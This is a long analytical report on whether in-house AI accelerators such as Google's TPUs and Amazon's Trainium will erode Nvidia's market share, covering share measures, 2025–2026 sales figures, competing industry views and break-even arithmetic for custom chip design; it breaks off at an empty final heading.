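# Will in-house AI chips erode Nvidia's market share, and when?

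## How large companies buy AI chips and how Nvidia's share is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip that does huge numbers of calculations in parallel, as AI models require. Nvidia, which began by making graphics chips for video games, earns more revenue from accelerators than any other company. Its accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which are general-purpose and programmable. AMD, a smaller rival, also sells GPUs. Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

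All four also design their own accelerators. Google's are TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon's main line is Trainium. An in-house chip, which the industry often calls custom silicon or an ASIC, is an accelerator designed by or for the company that will use it. An outside chip is one that a company buys from the firm that designed it. Nvidia stands to lose business if hyperscalers can use in-house chips for what they now pay Nvidia to provide. How much it has lost so far depends on what is counted. Different measures put Nvidia's market share for the same three months of 2025 anywhere from 38% to 92%.

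Buyers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until its output improves. In inference, they run the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question or write software. Nvidia does not report revenue from the two separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so readers cannot tell from its accounts how much of its business comes from each.

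### From design to data centre

The B300 is the GPU that made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025. Nvidia designs it but has no chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processor, and a further step, called advanced packaging, joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from other suppliers. The B300 then usually goes into a rack that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, wired to work as one machine. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, cites an estimate by analysts at the bank HSBC of about $3 million for such a rack, and a report that Apple paid $3.7 to $4 million. Nvidia sells some machines whole, while server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble others. A cloud company such as Microsoft buys the rack and installs it in a data centre, but another company may use it. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, gets its Nvidia computing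 power through cloud providers, according to Nvidia's press release as reposted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

Google's TPUs reach similar data centers through a different supply chain. Google designs the architecture. Broadcom, its design partner, turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC, and sells them to Google. According to Epoch AI, the users are Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the rest of Google, and outside customers who rent TPUs through Google's cloud service.

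The same manufacturer makes both chips, and they differ mainly in who designs them and who profits from the design. Google designs its own chips but also buys Nvidia's, and its cloud service was among the first to run racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. Cloud customers still ask for Nvidia chips more than any other kind, and a cloud company that stopped offering them would risk losing those customers.

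A chip designed in-house at one company can be sold to another. Broadcom, for example, planned to begin selling Google's TPUs directly to Anthropic in 2026. TPUs are not in-house chips for Anthropic, but they may still replace chips it would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

### A falling share, falling sales and a lost customer

People who say that in-house chips will hurt Nvidia may mean that its market share will fall, that its dollar sales will fall, or that a particular buyer will stop buying from it. Any of these can happen without the other two. For example, if a hyperscaler switched entirely to its own chips over two years while the whole market grew quickly, Nvidia would lose that buyer, but its total sales could still rise.

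| Spending on accelerators | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer A, on Nvidia chips | $20bn | $0 |
| Buyer A, on in-house chips | $5bn | $60bn |
| All other buyers, on Nvidia chips | $60bn | $160bn |
| All other buyers, on other chips | $15bn | $100bn |
| **Whole market** | **$100bn** | **$320bn** |
| **Nvidia's sales** | **$80bn** | **$160bn** |
| **Nvidia's share** | **80%** | **50%** |

In the example, Nvidia loses one of its best customers and its market share falls from 80% to 50%, but its sales double because the market more than triples. Sales equal share multiplied by the size of the market, so they rise whenever the market grows by a larger factor than the one by which the share shrinks. A drop from 80% to 50% divides the share by 1.6, so Nvidia's sales rise if the market grows by more than 60%.

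Nvidia's sales can also fall without in-house chips taking any of its share. If spending fell from $100 billion to $60 billion and every buyer cut back in proportion, Nvidia would keep its 80% share but lose $32 billion in sales.

A company that stops buying Nvidia chips can still use them. It can keep running the chips it already owns, which probably last three to six years. It can also rent more from a cloud provider, in which case Nvidia sells the chips to the provider instead.

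### Measures of market share

Investors care most about revenue, but this measure overstates Nvidia's share. Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of about 75%, while the usual estimate for a Google TPU includes only what Google pays Broadcom, not the cost of Google's own engineers. Counting units understates Nvidia's share, because a small chip counts as much as a large one.

Measuring computing power avoids both problems, but it requires converting different chips to a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of accelerator shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100,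 so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Analysts can measure either the computing power sold in a period or the total accumulated since some starting date. A change in what buyers choose shows up faster in sales for a period than in the accumulated total, which still includes everything sold in earlier years.

Epoch AI publishes its estimates by chip and quarter. The figures below come from adding up its rows for July to September 2025, the last complete quarter in that data.

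| What one counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Units, all accelerators | 38% |
| Computing power sold, all accelerators | 61% |
| Computing power accumulated since 2022, all accelerators | 64% |
| Spending, all accelerators | 77% |
| Computing power sold, Nvidia and AMD GPUs only | 92% |

Nvidia's share depends on which chips are counted. It has about 90% of the market for GPUs that anyone can buy from Nvidia or AMD, but about 60% when the count also includes chips from Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei.

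The 90% figure is nearly useless for measuring the effect of in-house chips because it covers only GPUs. If Google replaced every Nvidia GPU it buys with a TPU, Nvidia's share of the GPU market would hardly change. Revenue share also understates a shift to in-house chips, though less severely. Epoch AI prices a B300 at $43,000 and a TPU v7 at about $11,700, although their rated computing power is fairly similar. Moving a billion dollars of spending from B300s to TPUs would therefore change Nvidia's share of computing power much more than its share of revenue.

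### How reliable the estimates are

None of the companies regularly publishes how many chips it ships, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported AI computing revenue, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides by an estimated average price. For Google, it estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from TPUs and divides that by a price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, it relies on one disclosure about Trainium2, what is known about the largest Trainium data centres, and a few analysts' estimates.

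Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The range for the TPU v7 in the third quarter of 2025 is wider, from 24,000 to 78,000 chips around a central estimate of 51,000. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, for which it gives no range. The one outside check is a statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the later Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. That is a decent match for this kind of estimate, but it means that a change of two or three percentage points in any company's share is well within the error.

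The conversion uses each chip's rated performance, but real performance also depends on memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the bottleneck. The count also leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's, so the in-house total is slightly too low.

### Why Nvidia's accumulated share fell

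Nvidia's share of accumulated computing power in Epoch AI's data drops from 100% in early 2022 to about 65% in late 2025, but most of that drop comes from how the count was put together.

Epoch AI's data covers Nvidia's chips from the first quarter of 2022, Google's from the fourth quarter of that year, and those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei from the first quarter of 2024. Nvidia's share starts at 100% because the data initially includes no other company. It falls to 95% in the quarter when Google is added, slips to 87% by the end of 2023, and drops to 78% in the next quarter, when the other three are added. The two quarters when companies were added account for about 14 points of the 35-point fall in Nvidia's share.

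The rest of the decline comes from dilution. Nvidia made up 87% of the stock of chips counted up to the end of 2023, partly because the count left out its rivals' older chips. From then on, Nvidia supplied between 61% and 65% of new computing power each quarter. As these new chips are added to the stock, Nvidia's share of the total must fall towards the low sixties, even if it never loses an order to a competitor.

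Nvidia's share of new computing power is the better guide, and it barely moved, from 62% in the first quarter of 2024 to 61% in the third quarter of 2025. During 2023, when Google was the only other company in the data, it rose from 79% to 84%. Epoch AI does not correct for the missing companies because, it says, they made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its own data, they made up 9% of the accumulated total at that point, but 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. The omission probably matters little for the growth rate of total computing power, which Epoch AI set out to measure, but it matters a good deal for Nvidia's share.

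Google's share of new computing power grew from 13% to 20% between those two quarters, while Amazon's shrank from 14% to 10%. Their combined share rose from 27% to 30%, mostly taken from AMD and Huawei. The Amazon figures are rough, so only Google's rise is large enough to take seriously. The data also end in September 2025, more than a year before Nvidia's latest results.

### Who owns the chips

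Sales figures for each chip designer do not show which companies end up with the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its TPUs. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimated how much of Nvidia's sales went to each large buyer from Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle, a cloud company not usually grouped with those four. Estimates for individual buyers are less certain than the totals. Epoch AI says Google and Amazon may have cut back on Nvidia purchases as their own chips arrived in volume, but it thinks, based on reports of large orders, that neither's share fell as low as 5%.

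Nine per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026 is roughly $17 billion. Google spent an estimated $12 to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and some complete servers. Even so, Google, which has the most in-house computing power in the world, apparently still paid Nvidia at least as much as it paid for its own chips.

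### Nvidia's results to October 2026

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue and all other customers for $47.5 billion, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), which takes the split from Nvidia's earnings call and its finance chief's written commentary. An automated summary of the company's regulatory filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), gives the same two figures.

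Nvidia's "Hyperscale" category covers more than Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia defined it in its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) as revenue from public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the category, citing a change in that company's business model, and restated its earlier figures to match. The restatement raised hyperscale revenue for the quarter to January 2026 from $33.8 billion to $42.2 billion, or from 54% to 68% of data-centre sales. Comparing the original figures with those published after the change would therefore show a surge in hyperscale buying that did not happen.

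On the restated figures, hyperscalers provided 69% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 and 56% a year later. Their purchases from Nvidia grew by 71% over that year, but those of other customers, including the newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, nearly tripled. The fall in the hyperscalers' share is therefore not evidence that they were turning to their own chips.

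Nvidia expects sales to keep climbing. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, which has an extra week. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that on the November call, the first since Huang's resignation, management raised its growth outlook for the following fiscal year from 70% to roughly 75%. Neither Nvidia's total sales nor its sales to hyperscalers as a group had fallen by late 2026. But Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' chip spending can't be worked out from its accounts, because they don't include what hyperscalers spend on in-house chips. One hyperscaler could also have cut its orders sharply without the cut being visible in the group's $60.1 billion.

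## Three views of what in-house chips will do to Nvidia

Nvidia's accounts do not settle the question, so forecasts depend heavily on argument. The displacement view is that a few rich customers will switch to their own chips because Nvidia's cost so much. The durability view is that hardly anyone can build a chip good enough to be worth the trouble. The scarcity view is that both kinds of chip will sell as long as computing is in short supply, and that Nvidia will lose market share when demand slows. Many of the people making these arguments sell AI chips, buy them or finance companies that do.

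### The displacement view

In the April 2026 podcast episode *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel put to Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the case that hyperscalers' own chips will displace Nvidia's. He said that five hyperscalers provided about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and that its gross margin was over 70%. A hyperscaler's own chip could therefore be worse than Nvidia's and still save money: "It just needs to be not more than 70% worse." If Nvidia charges $100 for a chip that costs $30 to make, a buyer who can make its own for $30 breaks even at 30% of the performance, before counting design costs. The podcast's sponsors include Crusoe, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, so its commercial ties do not favour this view.

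In-house chips may be no worse than Nvidia's. Most of the work in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which repeats the same simple arithmetic on large grids of numbers. A TPU devotes much of its area to circuits that do this. A GPU also needs space for circuits that handle programs that branch or fetch data unpredictably. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Google and Anthropic had trained Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the three best models at the time, on TPUs.

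Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, says that a company that helps design a chip for its own language models "will outperform any GPU", and can do so at "half the cost". He made the claim on an earnings call on 2 September 2026, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. His example was Jalapeño, the first accelerator that Broadcom developed with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. But he compared it on OpenAI's own workloads, and with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra rather than the newer Vera Rubin. He also said that Google's new TPU 8i matches or beats Vera Rubin, but gave no figures.

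Broadcom profits from each of these chips. Custom accelerators brought it about $12 billion in the quarter Tan was reporting, roughly a ninth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following quarter. He expected Broadcom's AI revenue to double in each of the next two fiscal years. Broadcom also has a stake in its customers' finances, because it set up a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may guarantee part of the equipment's future value.

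A year earlier, Tan had said his customers were moving "towards compute self-sufficiency", according to AllMind's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. He added that Broadcom was gaining share with them, so by self-sufficiency he meant relying less on Nvidia and more on Broadcom.

Amazon and Google want cheaper computing for themselves, and they also compete with Nvidia by renting their chips to others. Contrary Research's *Cracks in NVIDIA's Compute Monopoly* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Amazon said early tests showed its chips to be 30% to 40% cheaper than the H100. The report comes from an investment firm whose clients may hold shares in the companies it covers. The Information's *Google Battles Nvidia with TPUs and OpenAI With Pretraining, Automating Wall Street* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Google was pitching TPUs to Meta and to financial institutions for their own data centres.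 Nvidia defended itself on X that week, which Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback that it’s posting*, took as a sign of alarm. Amazon and Google also earn money by renting out Nvidia's chips, so they have a reason not to criticize those chips too openly.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells chip analysis to subscribers, has supported at least part of this case. In December 2024 it predicted that Amazon would eventually have competitive chips for both training and inference. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), in the firm's newsletter of 4 December 2026, said that Amazon's chip programme "continues to build impressive momentum". SemiAnalysis has ties to several sides. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the GPU rental company CoreWeave are among the donors of more than $50 million of hardware for its benchmark tests,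 according to *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* (龙), a Chinese account of an interview with the firm's founder.

### The durability view

Huang argued for years that most custom chips would never matter. In Paris in June 2025, he said that "most of them are getting canceled" because there is no point in building a chip worse than one you can buy, Wccftech reported. On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked whether Anthropic's recent deals for both Nvidia systems and TPUs had changed his mind. Huang answered that Nvidia competes with teams rather than companies, and that "there just aren't that many teams in the world" who excel at such work, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang Explains Why ASICs Won’t Do Much*.

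In January 2026, reporters in Taipei asked Huang whether shipments of custom chips could overtake Nvidia's GPUs. *Jensen Huang Has No Fear Of Custom Chips From Tech Giants* (Gairola, 2026) quotes his reply: "I don't think so. And it doesn't make sense." Huang was Nvidia's chief executive and a large shareholder at the time. The answer depends on how chips are counted. By number of units, Epoch AI's estimates already put Nvidia below half of the market in late 2025.

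A better argument for Nvidia's durability is that it sells a whole machine and replaces it every year. In January 2026 it presented six redesigned chips at once, covering the processors and the networking that connects them. An in-house team has to beat the machine Nvidia will be selling when the team's chip is ready, perhaps two or three years after work begins. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that better manufacturing alone improves chips by about 25% a year. He said Nvidia had made its Blackwell generation up to 50 times as energy-efficient as the previous one, Hopper, by changing the chips, the network and the software together. According to 龙, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts the performance gain at about 30 times in the best set-ups and credits most of it to hardware.

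Nvidia also says that its chips suit more kinds of work. "We excel at every phase of AI", Huang said on the November 2025 call, in Benzinga's *Nvidia Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He often adds that GPUs run scientific simulations and process business data, but these uses explain little of Nvidia's recent growth, as Dwarkesh Patel told him. Continuing changes in AI itself matter more. If researchers invent a type of model that relies less on matrix multiplication, a flexible chip can run it at once, while a specialised one may need a redesign.

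Flexible chips are also easier to rent out. Huang said in April that most of the Nvidia chips at Amazon and Microsoft serve those companies' cloud customers. If he is right, an in-house chip that handles only a hyperscaler's own work would not replace most of its Nvidia orders. Dwarkesh Patel replied that much of this cloud demand comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other developers, who have the skill to use other chips. Huang rejected the premise, saying there were tens of thousands of AI companies.

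In the same interview, he dismissed the largest counterexample, saying "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend." In his account, Anthropic chose Google's and Amazon's chips because those companies had invested billions of dollars in it when Nvidia could not. He said it was his mistake not to have seen how badly AI developers needed money from their suppliers. Nvidia has since invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Five months later, Tan forecast that Anthropic would be Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027, which partly supports the claim that Anthropic is unique. But Tan also expected OpenAI to become the second largest in 2028, and Anthropic would be hard to call unique if a second leading developer bought custom chips on that scale.

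Some outside analysts agree with Huang's broader case. theCUBE Research, which sells research and event coverage to technology companies, argued after the January announcements that a chip company with a large lead in volume is "extraordinarily difficult" to catch unless its own actions or geopolitics hurt it. Kerravala wrote in November 2026 that Nvidia's real protection had always been the systems, software and supply chain around the chip, not the chip itself. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026), published in the trade paper DIGITIMES in June 2026, reported that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference. That would be bad news for Google and OpenAI, which designed their latest Broadcom chips mainly for inference.

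### The scarcity view

Both arguments can seem right while computing is scarce. Suppose a hyperscaler wants 100 units of computing and can get 40 from its own chips and at most 50 from Nvidia. It will take all 90. If its own chips come to supply 50, it will still buy 50 from Nvidia. Nvidia's share of the hyperscaler's computing falls, but Nvidia's sales stay the same.

Now suppose that the hyperscaler's own output is still 40 and its needs fall to 60. It has already paid to design its chip and probably reserved the factory capacity, so it uses all 40 of its own and buys 20 from Nvidia. Its total purchases fall by a third, but Nvidia's sales to it fall by 60%. The hyperscaler may not be able to cut its Nvidia purchases this much, because some of its cloud customers insist on Nvidia chips. The example is more realistic for a hyperscaler that uses more of its Nvidia fleet for its own work.

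Suppliers on both sides say computing is scarce now. Huang said in April 2026 that Nvidia had "a shortage of GPUs". Tan said in September that demand exceeded even Broadcom's forecast for 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who took over from Huang as interim chief executive, told CNBC on 17 November that hyperscalers wanted more of Nvidia's capacity. All three gain when investors believe this, but both companies' rapid sales growth makes it plausible.

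In-house chips could therefore grow enormously without hurting Nvidia. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, July 2026) reports an analyst's forecast of that outcome and calls it "not necessarily a problem for Nvidia".

It is much less clear how long the shortage will last. Huang said in April that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts longer than two or three years, although he was more worried about energy. Dylan Patel thinks the shortage will persist because each new model can do so much more useful work that demand grows faster than the supply of chips. If he is right, the slowdown that would hurt Nvidia may never come. He sees a different danger in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ending up with nearly all the demand, which would leave Nvidia with too few customers who depend on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that Huang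 financed neoclouds, the newer chip-rental companies such as CoreWeave, for this reason.

That support could make a slowdown worse for Nvidia, which could lose orders and have to pay out on guarantees at the same time. Nvidia has guaranteed some customers' obligations so that they can borrow more cheaply, and has promised some neoclouds a minimum income from their chips. These guarantees came to $530 billion before offsets in the quarter to July 2026, up from $184 billion a quarter earlier, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker* (Parekh, 2026). In *Nvidia's Risky Business*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) warned in August that Nvidia was adding significantly to the risk of the whole build-out.

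#### In-house chips as a bargaining tool

A variant of this view is that hyperscalers build chips mainly to get better terms from Nvidia. A buyer with a working alternative can threaten to use it unless Nvidia lowers its price, delivers sooner or invests in the buyer's business. Nvidia might then keep its share of computing power but earn less on each chip. Even a cancelled chip might not be a failure, since it could have paid for itself by securing a discount. But the threat has to be believable, and a buyer that has never made a chip in volume will struggle to put pressure on a supplier with other customers waiting.

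Huang said that Nvidia does not raise prices when demand surges or sell to the highest bidder, and that it generally fills orders in the sequence they arrive. If so, a buyer has little to gain by haggling over its place in the queue. But he also said he would not repeat the mistake of letting rivals finance an AI developer, so alternatives to Nvidia's chips may already have won some customers investment from Nvidia, if not lower prices.

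### Nvidia after Huang

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after disclosures about his personal conduct, and the board says it does not intend to bring him back. According to *AI: Nvidia Beyond Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), Kress is serving as interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, and the board is looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

The durability view faces its first test without the man most associated with it. Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia's ambition and its commitment to customers would not change. Kerravala reports that the company has planned its products through Feynman in 2028 and has supply agreements to the end of the decade. Hyperscalers also got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. Kress said of Nvidia's customers on CNBC, "They are all continuing to be with us." But they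 could all remain customers even if every hyperscaler were shifting work to its own chips, and Kress had reason to calm investors after a week when Nvidia's shares fell sharply.

Plans already in place are a poor guide to what will follow them. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the next one to three years will matter more than the next few quarters. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period* (Chen and Yin, 2026) includes whether Nvidia can keep up its pace of new products among the things to watch. Kerravala thinks the company has shown that it can carry out its plans without Huang, but has not shown who will decide its direction next.

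Analysts quickly disagreed about whether rivals would benefit from Jensen Huang's exit. Analysts cited in *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (Revell, 2026) still called Nvidia the "clear leader" in AI chips. CBS News reported in *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies* (2026) that Wall Street analysts expected his exit to hurt the company. Patience (2026) argued in *No Leather Jacket Required* that Nvidia may well be better off without him.

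The clearest early effect may be on neoclouds. Parekh relates that one neocloud executive told The Information that the company was now considering Google and AMD chips, which it had avoided for fear of offending Huang. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that some customers stayed with Nvidia for Huang's money and favour as well as for his chips. Kress may also be slower to offer financial support. She had pushed back on a proposed $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, which Nvidia then cut in half, and on the November call she promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026). Fewer guarantees would leave Nvidia less exposed if demand slowed, but would also weaken the customers Huang had cultivated as a counterweight to the hyperscalers.

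### Where the views part

**Cost.** Tan says a custom chip does the same work for half the money. Huang replies that design partners keep margins of about 65%, compared with Nvidia's 70%, and asks, "What are you really saving?" He also complains that Google and Amazon will not enter their chips in SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark. Epoch AI's price estimates fit Tan's claim better, but a fair comparison must also include the costs of design, networking, power and software.

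The durability view holds only if most in-house projects fail or arrive late. Google's latest TPUs show how much can depend on the team. Tan says Broadcom is already shipping its version, the 8i. He says the 8t, which Google is developing with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, started earlier but is still behind. Tan was promoting Broadcom's skill, but his account also supports Huang's point that few teams can do this work.

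**Software.** Developers usually program Nvidia's GPUs through its software platform, CUDA, and many have years of code that relies on it. Dwarkesh Patel argues that the largest buyers can write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a chip, and that AI is becoming good at writing them too. Huang says Nvidia's engineers can still often double the speed of an AI lab's software. Dylan Patel thinks AI models tie users to Nvidia more than CUDA does. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, designed its open model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on TPUs, whereas Anthropic's models suit TPUs well. On his account, leaving Nvidia would be hardest for users of open models and easiest for the leading developers.

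**Capacity.** A hyperscaler with an excellent chip design still needs factories to make the chips. Parekh puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $279 billion. Tan says Broadcom has secured enough supply to meet its forecasts through 2028. If capacity runs short, market share will depend partly on who reserved it first.

**Source of demand.** Tan believes a few leading AI developers account for the vast majority of demand, whereas Huang sees a broad market with room for thousands of buyers. Which chips developers choose also depends on how they use them. In *Nvidia Management on GPU vs. Custom ASIC Debate*, the technology analyst Ben Bajarin (2025) described the choice as between the flexibility of a GPU and the efficiency of a specialised chip. A company still inventing new kinds of model has reason to pay for flexibility, while one serving a settled model to millions of paying users has more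 to gain from a cheap chip that does one job well.

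## When designing a chip costs less than buying one

A company that designs its own accelerator spends a large sum before it has a usable chip, then saves money on each chip it would otherwise have bought. The design pays off only if the company needs enough chips and each one does enough work. Dwarkesh Patel's 70% threshold leaves out the cost of designing, housing and powering the chips. A company that needs twice as many chips for the same work may also need twice the space and electricity.

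### The break-even calculation

A buyer can compare two chips using three numbers. The price covers the accelerator and its share of the rack. The site cost covers the building, cooling and electricity over the chip's life. Relative performance is the useful work that the in-house chip does, as a fraction of what the Nvidia chip does. For each Nvidia chip the buyer replaces:

**Saving = (outside price + site cost) − (in-house price + site cost) ÷ relative performance**

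**Break-even volume = one-off design cost ÷ saving**

Dividing by relative performance turns the cost of one in-house chip into the cost of enough in-house chips to replace one of Nvidia's.

Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $40,000, an in-house chip costs $20,000, and either one costs $20,000 to house and power over its life. The total is then $60,000 for the Nvidia chip and $40,000 for the in-house chip. If the in-house chip does 0.8 times as much work, the buyer needs 1.25 of them to replace one Nvidia chip, at a cost of $50,000. The buyer saves $10,000 for each Nvidia chip replaced, so it recovers a design cost of $1 billion by replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips with 125,000 of its own.

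| Relative performance | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | Break-even volume (Nvidia chips replaced) | Saving if Nvidia charges $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $20,000 | 50,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.9 | $15,600 | 64,000 | $5,600 |
| 0.8 | $10,000 | 100,000 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $2,900 | 350,000 | −$7,100 |
| 0.67 | $0 | never | −$10,000 |

If an in-house chip's performance falls from 0.8 to 0.7 of Nvidia's, the break-even volume more than triples, and at 0.67 the chip doesn't break even at any volume. Nvidia can also raise the break-even volume by cutting its price. At $30,000 per Nvidia chip, a buyer whose own chip runs at 0.8 saves nothing by using it.

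Site costs also change Dwarkesh Patel's calculation. With site costs of $20,000 per chip, an in-house chip priced at $12,000, or 30% of the price of Nvidia's, needs 53% of the Nvidia chip's performance to break even, rather than 30%.

Power shortages raise that threshold again. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis analysis, identified power as Google's main bottleneck, ahead of chip supply. If a shortage doubled the site cost in the illustrative case to $40,000, the saving at a relative performance of 0.8 would halve, and the in-house chip would have to exceed 0.75 to save anything. A buyer with too few powered buildings has good reason to fill them with the fastest chips it can get.

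Once a company has paid for a chip's design, that cost no longer affects whether it should keep making the chip. Production makes sense as long as each chip saves money, even if the project will never repay its cost. The design cost matters again when the company decides whether to start the next generation.

### Design costs and partners' margins

The $1 billion is the hardest of these figures to check, because Google and Amazon do not report what they spend designing each chip. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a detailed breakdown of design costs for much simpler chips at late-2016 prices. It includes engineers' pay, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, the design of the package, and masks, the stencils a factory uses to print circuits. The total for a small neural-network chip was $3.3 million on a 40-nanometre manufacturing process, $4.3 million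 at 28 nanometres and $8.6 million at 16. Masks made up $5.7 million of the last figure.

Those totals are far too low for a chip meant to compete with Nvidia's. They include 30 person-months for the main design work, while a modern accelerator needs a large team, fast links between thousands of chips, and its own software. The cost breakdown is more useful for showing how quickly costs rise with newer manufacturing processes. Masks for the newest process studied cost 89 times as much as masks for the oldest.

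The design cost matters much less to a very large buyer. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to take about a million TPUs. Spread over that many chips, a $1 billion design adds $1,000 to each, and a $5 billion design adds $5,000. For a company that needs 50,000 chips, the $1 billion design would add $20,000 to each, which doubles the price of the in-house chip in the illustrative case.

Most buyers also pay a design partner, whose gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) reduces the saving. Huang puts gross margins at 65% for partners and 70% for Nvidia. At those margins, a custom chip that cost as much to make as Nvidia's would be only 14% cheaper. It would be 29% cheaper at Nvidia's actual margin of about 75%.

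Patel and colleagues accept that Broadcom charges Google "a hefty margin" but think the gap is wider than Huang suggests. Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including the ordinary processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables, whereas Google pays Broadcom's margin on much less. Margins also vary by design partner. Creative Strategies' *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* compares Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek and two Taiwanese firms, Alchip and GUC. It puts margins highest for partners that manage a whole project and lower for those that only turn a finished design into a manufacturable chip. The partners with the highest margins also face the most pressure from customers who want to take over the work. A buyer with a capable team can therefore pay less by doing more of the design itself, though it also takes on more of the risk.

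Production costs also suggest that Broadcom's margin on TPUs may be lower than Huang's figure of 65%. At a 75% margin, a $43,000 B300 costs Nvidia very roughly $11,000 to make. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $11,700 for a finished TPU v7, including Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom kept 65% of that price, the TPU would cost only about $4,100 to make. The B300 has more memory, which accounts for part of the gap, but a lower Broadcom margin may account for some of it too.

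Older chips show a similar difference. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 costs $25,000, while the same rated computing power costs about $13,000 with Google's TPU v5p, $5,900 with Amazon's Trainium2 and $4,400 with Google's TPU v6e. None of these prices includes the cost of the hyperscalers' own engineers, and comparing chips by rated speed makes the cheapest ones look better than they are in practice. The v6e has only two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's five, which made it "painful to use for novices", according to Patel and colleagues.

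An outside customer pays more for a TPU than Google does. Broadcom was to sell 400,000 TPUs directly to Anthropic in finished racks, which Patel and colleagues valued at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI cites Nvidia rack prices that come to between $42,000 and $56,000 per GPU. If site costs add $20,000 per chip to both, Anthropic would break even on a TPU with 59% to 73% of the GPU's performance, depending on the GPU's price, and it has no chip design to pay for.

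### The two-for-two rule

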